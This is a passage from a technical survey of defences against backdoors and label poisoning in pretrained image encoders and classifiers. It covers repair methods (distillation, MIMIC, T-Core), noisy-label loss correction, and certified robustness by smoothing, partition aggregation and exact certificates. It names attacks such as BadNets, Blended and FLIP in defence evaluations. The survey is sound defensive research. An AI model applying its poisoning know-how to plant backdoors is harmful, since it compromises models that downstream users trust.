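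which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Layers with more mutual information get more weight when the student copies the teacher's attention maps. A second part of the loss brings the two encoders' final features together.

Han, Sun and colleagues prove that mutual information never decreases towards the output, and conclude that the useful knowledge lies mostly in the last layer. The proof relies only on each layer computing its output from the one before, so it holds for any encoder and can't be used to distinguish useful knowledge from malicious knowledge. They also observe that mutual information stays close to zero for triggered images, as one would expect if all triggered images have nearly the same features, because a constant carries no information. MIMIC's protection therefore probably comes mainly from the student's random start and clean training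 images, while the layer weights help it recover accuracy.

MIMIC reportedly reduces attack success greatly with less than 5% of the clean data, and outperforms seven earlier methods, including one that unlearns the trigger DECREE finds. DECREE's triggers were good enough to identify a backdoored encoder but not to remove the backdoor. If the 5% refers to the pre-training set, a small research dataset would need few clean images, but CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs would require up to 20 million verified images. MIMIC was also among the six defences that were unreliable against the dormant backdoor.

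### When the downstream data may be poisoned too

Distillation and MIMIC both require the defender to have some trusted images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues consider a user who has only a downloaded encoder and a labelled downstream dataset, and who can train only the last few layers. The encoder, the dataset or both may contain a backdoor.

Older detectors do badly in this setting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues poisoned a CIFAR-10 training set so that 20% of the target class carried a trigger, then trained a classifier on top of an encoder pre-trained on other images. The table shows the results after each detector had removed the images it flagged. Unlike BadNets, the Blended attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole image.

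| Detector | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: attack success | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 92.2 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Activation clustering | 82.9 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 82.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 78.3 | 59.2 | 78.4 | 39.2 |
| SPECTRE | 76.5 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 68.6 |
| ASSET | 84.3 | 64.7 | 83.8 | 87.1 |

The poisoned images don't stand out in the features, as in Dey and Islam's tests with a frozen encoder. Comparing each image with its label worked better in those tests, but it requires an encoder that the attacker hasn't tampered with. If the attacker has also poisoned the encoder with the same trigger, triggered images will have the features of the target class, so their wrong labels will appear to fit.

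The method that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose, T-Core, looks for clean examples instead of poisoned ones, since finding a few trustworthy images is easier than finding every bad one:

1. It selects a few images per class whose relations to other images stay stable from layer to layer.
2. It trains a model to get these images wrong while still learning the rest of the data. Images whose loss rises most probably share the features of the trusted ones, so it adds them to the clean set.
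3. It uses the clean set to damage and then restore the encoder's performance, and observes which channels (groups of neurons that respond to one kind of pattern) it can trust.
4. It trains the classifier with the trusted images and channels, and gradually admits more images.

The three repairs therefore ask for different things from the defender.

| Method | Clean data the defender must supply | Starting point | Reported result |
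|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | a small set | student trained briefly on clean images | attack success from 80.87% to 27.51%, accuracy down 6.35% |
| MIMIC | less than 5% | student with random weights | lower attack success than seven earlier methods |
| T-Core | none | the suspect encoder and dataset | more effective than 14 other defences |

The results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different attacks and gave the defender different resources. T-Core has the broadest test, with five attacks on encoders, seven on datasets and five image collections. Its first step, selecting stable images, is its weak point, because a mistake there would cause more poisoned images to be treated as clean later. This step should be easiest when poison is a minority of each class. In the latent-class attack on CIFAR-10, half of the images labelled as the target class belonged to the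 hidden class and formed a separate natural group, so T-Core might well select some of them as trusted examples.

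## Which guarantees limit the effect of corrupted labels?

If labels flip at random and the flip rate is known, a corrected loss removes their average effect on training, but training then needs more data. If an attacker chooses the flips, a certificate can prove that a prediction stays the same for up to a stated number of them, typically a few hundred of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10. Both kinds of guarantee cover only the labels used in the training stage they analyse, so a guarantee for a downstream classifier usually doesn't cover the labels used to train its encoder.

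### Correcting the loss for random flips

Suppose there are two classes and every label flips independently with a known probability $r$ below one half. Let $\ell(y)$ be the model's loss on an image if the label is $y$, and let $\bar y$ be the other class. Natarajan and colleagues proposed in 2013 to train on the corrected loss

$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-r)\,\ell(y) - r\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2r}.$$

An image of true class $y$ keeps its label with probability $1-r$ and gets the other label with probability $r$. In the average of the two corrected losses, the terms with $\ell(\bar y)$ cancel:

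$$(1-r)\,\tilde\ell(y) + r\,\tilde\ell(\bar y) = \frac{(1-r)^2 - r^2}{1-2r}\,\ell(y) = \ell(y).$$

With the corrected loss, noisy labels give the same loss on average as clean ones. For example, a model might assign a truck photograph a probability of 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "automobile". Its cross-entropy loss is 0.11 with the right label and 2.30 with the wrong one. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.63 with the right label and 3.03 with the wrong one, and their average, weighted 80 to 20, is again 0.11.

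The correction makes each label less informative. It widens the gap between the two losses from 2.20 to 3.66, a factor of $1/(1-2r)$. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting this takes roughly $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as much data. That is 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. The term $1-2r$ is the two-class version of the factor by which symmetric noise weakens the average training signal.

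This guarantee holds only if the model can't fit every label separately. The corrected loss has no lower limit, so a large network that memorises all its labels, right and wrong, can drive it towards minus infinity without learning anything about trucks. The correction is therefore safer for a linear probe than for a full network trained to completion.

*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) weights the examples instead, and lets the two classes have different flip rates. An image $x$ with label $y$ gets the weight

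$$\frac{P(y \mid x) - \rho_{\bar y}}{(1-\rho_y-\rho_{\bar y})\,P(y \mid x)},$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that such an image carries the label $y$ in the noisy data, and $\rho_y$ and $\rho_{\bar y}$ are the flip rates of the two classes. With both rates at 20%, a label with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets zero. If the probabilities and rates are accurate, no weight is negative, so the loss keeps its lower limit.

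### When the rate is wrong or varies between images

In practice, developers have to estimate the flip rate from the data or from a label audit. If they correct with $\hat r$ when the true rate is $r$, the average corrected loss becomes

$$\frac{(1-r-\hat r)\,\ell(y) + (r-\hat r)\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2\hat r}.$$

If the true noise rate is 20%, an estimate of 10% gives an average loss of $0.875\,\ell(y) + 0.125\,\ell(\bar y)$, the same as training with 12.5% noise. An estimate of 30% is more dangerous because it gives $1.25\,\ell(y) - 0.25\,\ell(\bar y)$, which falls as the loss on the other label rises. With cross-entropy, the model can lower this average without limit by becoming more confident, even with unlimited data. A low estimate is therefore safer when the developer is unsure of the rate.

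A correct average rate is not enough if some images are harder to label than others. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), a lemma relates a classifier's error rate on noisy labels to its error rate $R$ on true ones. For two classes, the relation works out as

$$R_{\text{noisy}} = \bar r + (1-2\bar r)\,R + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(r(x),\, g(x)\bigr),$$

where $r(x)$ is the flip rate at image $x$, $\bar r$ is its average, and $g(x)$ is the probability that the classifier is right about $x$. If every image has the same flip rate, the covariance is zero and the classifier with the fewest errors on noisy labels also has the fewest true errors. Otherwise the order can reverse.

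Suppose half the images are sharp and always correctly labelled, and half are blurry with 40% of their labels flipped.

| Classifier | Errors on sharp images | Errors on blurry images | True error rate | Error rate on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| B | 0% | 30% | 15% | 23% |

Classifier B has a lower error rate than A on the noisy labels, although it makes three times as many real errors. With a uniform flip rate of 20%, the noisy error rates would be 23% for A and 29% for B, which would rank them correctly. In the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, the error rate also varies between images, so a correction based on a single rate is not guaranteed to work on them.

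### Guarantees for single predictions

An average flip rate is no help against an attacker, who picks the labels that do the most damage. A certificate is a proof that the prediction for a particular test image would stay the same if anyone changed up to a stated number of training labels. Researchers summarise certificates by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate for that many flips.

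The proof also applies to labels that an attacker has already altered. If a defender obtains a certificate for 100 flips from such labels, and the attacker changed no more than 100, the original labels would have given the same prediction. But the certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct. A classifier that always predicts "truck" doesn't change its predictions under any number of flips, and its certified accuracy on ten balanced classes is 10%.

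A certificate can also cover a backdoor planted by changing only labels, such as FLIP, because an image with a trigger is a test input like any other. But the defender would need a certificate for that image, and certified accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't measure how often triggered images would be certified.

### Smoothing over the labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, defend against an attacker's label flips by adding random ones. In principle, the defender flips each training label with probability $q$, trains a classifier, repeats this many times and takes a vote among the classifiers. A few flips by the attacker are hard to distinguish from the random ones, so they can shift the vote only slightly.

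For two classes, if the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, the prediction is safe against $m$ flips as long as

$$m \le \frac{\ln\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With $q = 0.1$, the losing share of the vote must be about 34 times smaller for each additional flip certified. Certifying a prediction against ten flips requires that fewer than one retrained classifier in seven quadrillion disagree with the majority. With $q = 0.3$, the losing share only has to halve for each flip, but the noisier labels make the vote closer.

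Nobody can retrain a network quadrillions of times, so Rosenfeld and colleagues restrict the method to linear classifiers fitted by least squares on fixed features. The score for a test image is then a weighted sum $\sum_i a_i y_i$ of the training labels, coded as 0 and 1. The weights $a_i$ depend on the features but not on the labels, so the defender can bound how often random label flips would push the sum across the decision threshold. Computing the certificate requires no sampling and takes about as long as ordinary classification, plus time proportional to the number of training examples.

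On CIFAR-10, with features from SimCLR, the smoothed classifier's predictions were correct and certified against 175 label flips for half the test images. Certified accuracy stayed above 10%, the accuracy of a constant classifier, up to 427 flips, just under 1% of the labels. In another test, on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, an attack with at most 23 flips could change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips.

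These results assume an attacker who chooses a new set of flips for every test image. A real attacker can usually alter the training set only once, so accuracy on the whole test set should be higher than the certified accuracy.

### Splitting the labels among many voters

Partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced, allows deep networks. The version for label flips works as follows:

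1. Sort the training images by their pixel values and divide them into $k$ groups, without looking at the labels.
2. Train one classifier per group. Each may use every training image, but only the labels in its own group.
3. Classify a test image by a vote of the $k$ classifiers.

Changing a label can't move its image to another group, so one flip affects at most one classifier. Suppose 50 classifiers vote, 38 for "truck", 8 for "automobile" and 4 for other classes. In the worst case, each flip turns a "truck" vote into an "automobile" vote and cuts the lead of 30 by two. After 14 flips "truck" still leads by 24 to 22, so 14 flips cannot change the result. A 15th flip would tie the vote at 23, and "truck" would still win if the rule for ties favours it.

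Levine and Feizi used partition aggregation to certify at least half the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 label flips. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the method certified at least half the images against over 600 flips, with a clean accuracy above 93%. The smoothed linear classifier had a clean accuracy below 60% on MNIST and couldn't certify most images against even 200 flips. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, partition aggregation certified at least half the images against 176 flips.

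The guarantees weaken sharply if the attacker can also add or remove images. For that case, Levine and Feizi train each classifier only on its own group of images, and on CIFAR-10 the certificate for half the test images covers just nine insertions or deletions. Most of the protection against label flips therefore depends on trusting the images, because every classifier can then learn from all of them.

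The main drawback is the number of networks that must be trained. With $k$ voting networks, a certificate can cover at most $k/2$ flipped labels, even if the vote is unanimous. Certifying hundreds of flips therefore takes hundreds or thousands of training runs. Each network also has fewer labels to learn from: with 1,000 groups, each CIFAR-10 classifier gets only 50.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this trade-off is close to unavoidable. Its unproven conjecture is that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to $N/n$, and no more. If this is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner reaches that limit up to a constant factor. The conjecture also suggests why good features matter. They let a classifier learn from fewer labels,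 so the training set can be split among more voters.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Smoothing and voting can underestimate robustness. If they certify 100 flips, the real limit might be 101 or 1,000. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives the real limit for networks with infinitely wide layers.

Training such a network with a suitable loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine that compares examples using a similarity measure $Q$ derived from the network, called the neural tangent kernel. The attacker must then choose label flips that change the sign of the retrained machine's output. Sabanayagam and colleagues rewrite this problem exactly as an optimisation problem with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables. The prediction is safe if the best attack leaves the sign unchanged;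 otherwise, the solution is a working attack.

The search time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so the tests used graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations, with 10 or 20 labels per class. In one two-class citation network with 20 labels in total, an attack on 5% of the labels, which is a single flip, left a certified accuracy of 79.1% for APPNP, a model that uses the links, and 22.7% for a plain neural network that ignores them. With four flips, no individual prediction could be certified.

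They also computed how one fixed set of flips can affect many test points at once. With the same four flips, more than 40% of predictions stayed certifiably unchanged for the graph models they compared. This share includes predictions that were already wrong, which the attacker had no need to change.

The certificate is exact only in the limit of infinite width. For a finite network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the output differs from the machine's by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with high probability. Increasing $w$ from a thousand to a million makes this bound about 16 times smaller. But without knowing the constant, we can't tell whether a particular network is wide enough for its certificate to hold.

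### Looking inside the voters

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the exact approach fast enough for CIFAR-10. It restricts the support vector machine so strongly that every training example gets the same weight, regardless of the labels. With labels of +1 and −1, the prediction for a test image $t$ becomes the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$, a vote in which training images more similar to $t$ count more.

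The best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first. Suppose six training images contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, −3 and −1 to the winning class, for a total of 10. Flipping the largest turns 5 into −5 and brings the total to 0, and flipping the next brings it to −8. One flip therefore cannot change the prediction, if a tie counts as unchanged, but two can. For a single network, the method only needs to sort the contributions, and it remains exact when extended to several classes.

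Mohgaonkar and colleagues' second step improves the certificate for an ensemble. Levine and Feizi assume that one flipped label can change any classifier's vote. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2. If ties go against the winner, Levine and Feizi's rule certifies the prediction against two flips. But if changing each vote takes 40 flips, an attacker needs 120 flips to change three votes, so the prediction is safe against 119. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute this number for every classifier and class, then find the combination that changes the ensemble's prediction with the fewest flips.

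With strongly regularised wide networks on CIFAR-10, ten voters certified a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 voters. The headline claim of up to 26.5% more flips with 100 times fewer partitions is based on this comparison, which uses the same type of classifier in both ensembles. Levine and Feizi reported a higher figure, more than 300 flips, with other classifiers. The advantage of few voters disappeared when regularisation was weak, as each voter's prediction was easy to change and the median rose almost in proportion to the number of voters.

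| CIFAR-10 certificate | Classifier | Flips covered | For which test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | smoothed linear classifier | 175 | half of all images |
| Levine and Feizi | ensemble of deep networks | over 300 | at least half of all images |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | ten wide networks | 219 | half of the correctly classified images |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | one wide network | up to 1,000 | a small but non-trivial share |

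The last row is the strongest evidence against heavy partitioning, since the older rule cannot certify any ensemble of 1,000 voters against 1,000 label flips. But certification is slow, taking about 5 seconds per image with 50 voters and just under 2 minutes with 500. The 10,000 test images would therefore take about 14 hours with 50 voters and up to 14 days with 500.

Even 1,000 flips is only 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels, and the cleanest label set in CIFAR-10N has about 4,500 errors. Certificates of this size cover a limited attack but not ordinary annotation errors. FLIP reached a success rate of 87.2% with 500 flips, and at that number half the test images are no longer certified.

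### Bounding every weight during training

The certificates discussed so far require a special classifier, but Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) analyse ordinary gradient training in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. For each weight, they keep an interval that contains every value the weight could reach under any permitted attack. At each training step, they compute the lowest and highest possible gradient and widen the interval accordingly.

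One method tracks the interval in which each weight must lie during training. For example, if a weight lies between 0.50 and 0.52, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient lies between −0.2 and 0.3, the new weight must lie between 0.47 and 0.54. After the last step, the method certifies a prediction if every combination of weights within the intervals gives the same answer. It needs no ensemble, and it covers altered images and backdoors as well as flipped labels. Sosnin and colleagues applied it to data on energy consumption, medical imaging and autonomous driving.

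The intervals can only grow, because each step adds the full range of possible gradients. They also grow faster than any real attack could make them, because the calculation uses the worst training examples for each weight separately, while an attacker must pick one set for all weights. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds become useless within a few training steps, especially with many classes. When they trained a linear layer for two epochs on SimCLR features of CIFAR-10 to compare the methods, their own exact certificate was clearly stronger at every setting they tried. The comparison comes from a competing team and the two classifiers were not identical, but Sosnin and colleagues also describe their own bounds as potentially loose.

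### Combining several kinds of corruption

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, extend smoothing to attackers who corrupt more than labels. Their certificates hold within four limits: how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far each image may change, how far each label may change, and how far the test image may change. The last limit matters for backdoors because a label-only certificate for a triggered image proves only that the flipped labels didn't change its prediction. The trigger alone might still make a clean model misclassify the image.

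The defender draws random samples of the data, adds noise to the images and labels, trains a classifier on each sample, and takes a vote on the test input, which also has noise added. Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ, to bound how far an attack could shift the distribution of these noisy training sets. They then compute the smallest lead that the winning class could have after a shift of that size, and certify the prediction if that class would still win.

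Random sampling helps because many samples contain no altered examples. If an attacker alters 100 of 50,000 examples and each classifier trains on 500 random draws, about 37% of the classifiers train on no altered examples. The proof groups the samples by how many altered examples they contain and bounds each group separately, so the defender doesn't have to consider every possible sample.

Earlier methods needed a new proof for each combination of noise and attacker. Rose and Oprea recover several of the earlier certificates as special cases and add new ones, for instance for Gaussian noise on the images of randomly sampled training sets. Their method requires many training runs. The defender also has to estimate the vote shares from a finite number of classifiers, so the certificate holds with high probability, unlike the deterministic certificates for smoothed linear classifiers and partition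 aggregation.

### The labels behind the encoder

When an encoder is trained on labels, these certificates don't cover corruption in those labels, because the proof takes the features as given. In two tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the features for dogs and fish came from a ResNet-50 trained on the labels of ImageNet's other classes, and the features for the digits 1 and 7 came from a network trained on the labels of the other eight digits. The certificate for 23 flips counts only flips among the 1,800 dog and fish labels. It doesn't cover changes to the ImageNet labels, which would change the features.

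Features learned from poisoned labels could hurt performance, so Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest learning features without labels where no suitable ones exist. They do this in their CIFAR-10 test, as do Mohgaonkar and colleagues in their image experiments. The certificate then covers every label used in training, but both stages still rely on clean images. The proof doesn't extend to clean-label poisoning, in which an image is altered so that it no longer fits its label. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the certificate covers this case because it amounts to changing the label, but altering an image also changes its features and therefore the weights $a_i$, which are fixed in the proof.

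To cover both stages, a proof would have to limit how far pre-training errors can move the features. The simple classifier of Mohgaonkar and colleagues shows how the two effects would add up. Suppose $Q_{ti}$ is the dot product of two feature vectors of length one, and corrupted pre-training labels can move each vector by at most $\delta$. Every $Q_{ti}$ then changes by at most $2\delta + \delta^2$. With $N$ training images whose contributions $s_i$ add up to $S$, a two-class prediction is safe against $m$ downstream flips if

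$$2\sum_{m\ \text{largest}} s_i + N\,(2\delta+\delta^2) < S.$$

If the average contribution $S/N$ is 0.1, the features are allowed to move by less than 5% of their length, even when every downstream label is correct. If downstream flips use up half the margin, the limit falls to about 2.5%. Proving a value of $\delta$ for a real encoder is difficult. The weight intervals of Sosnin and colleagues could in principle supply one, because downstream training could start from the intervals produced by pre-training. But pre-training takes many steps, and the intervals widen at each one.

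Partition aggregation can cover both training stages more directly. In its proof, each voter is a fixed procedure that turns training data into a prediction, and that procedure can include training an encoder. A developer could split the pre-training labels and the downstream labels into $k$ groups each, and give every voter its own encoder and classifier. Each flipped label at either stage would then affect only one voter, so the winner of a 38-to-8 vote would not change with up to 14 flips in total across both stages.

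With 50 voters, each encoder would get only about 26 ImageNet labels per class. The certificate could cover at most 25 flipped labels, far fewer than the roughly 64,000 wrong labels ImageNet would have at a 5% noise rate. Only the encoder's developer could use this method, because someone who downloads a finished encoder can't split its training data.

Random errors are easier to combine across the two stages, at least in an idealised case. Suppose that both tasks depend on the same features, and that the downstream error is at most $A/\sqrt{n} + B/\sqrt{m}$ for $n$ pre-training labels and $m$ downstream labels. If both tasks have two classes, with flip rates $r$ and $s$, and developers correct the loss at both stages, the limit becomes

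$$\frac{A}{(1-2r)\sqrt{n}} + \frac{B}{(1-2s)\sqrt{m}}.$$

A pre-training flip rate of 20% would raise the first term by two thirds, but more pre-training data could offset this increase. The bound assumes random flips at known rates, a pre-training task varied enough to reveal every feature needed for the new task, and downstream images from the same distribution as the pre-training images. The last assumption does not hold in the out-of-domain tests by Chen and colleagues, where pre-training noise was most consistently harmful.
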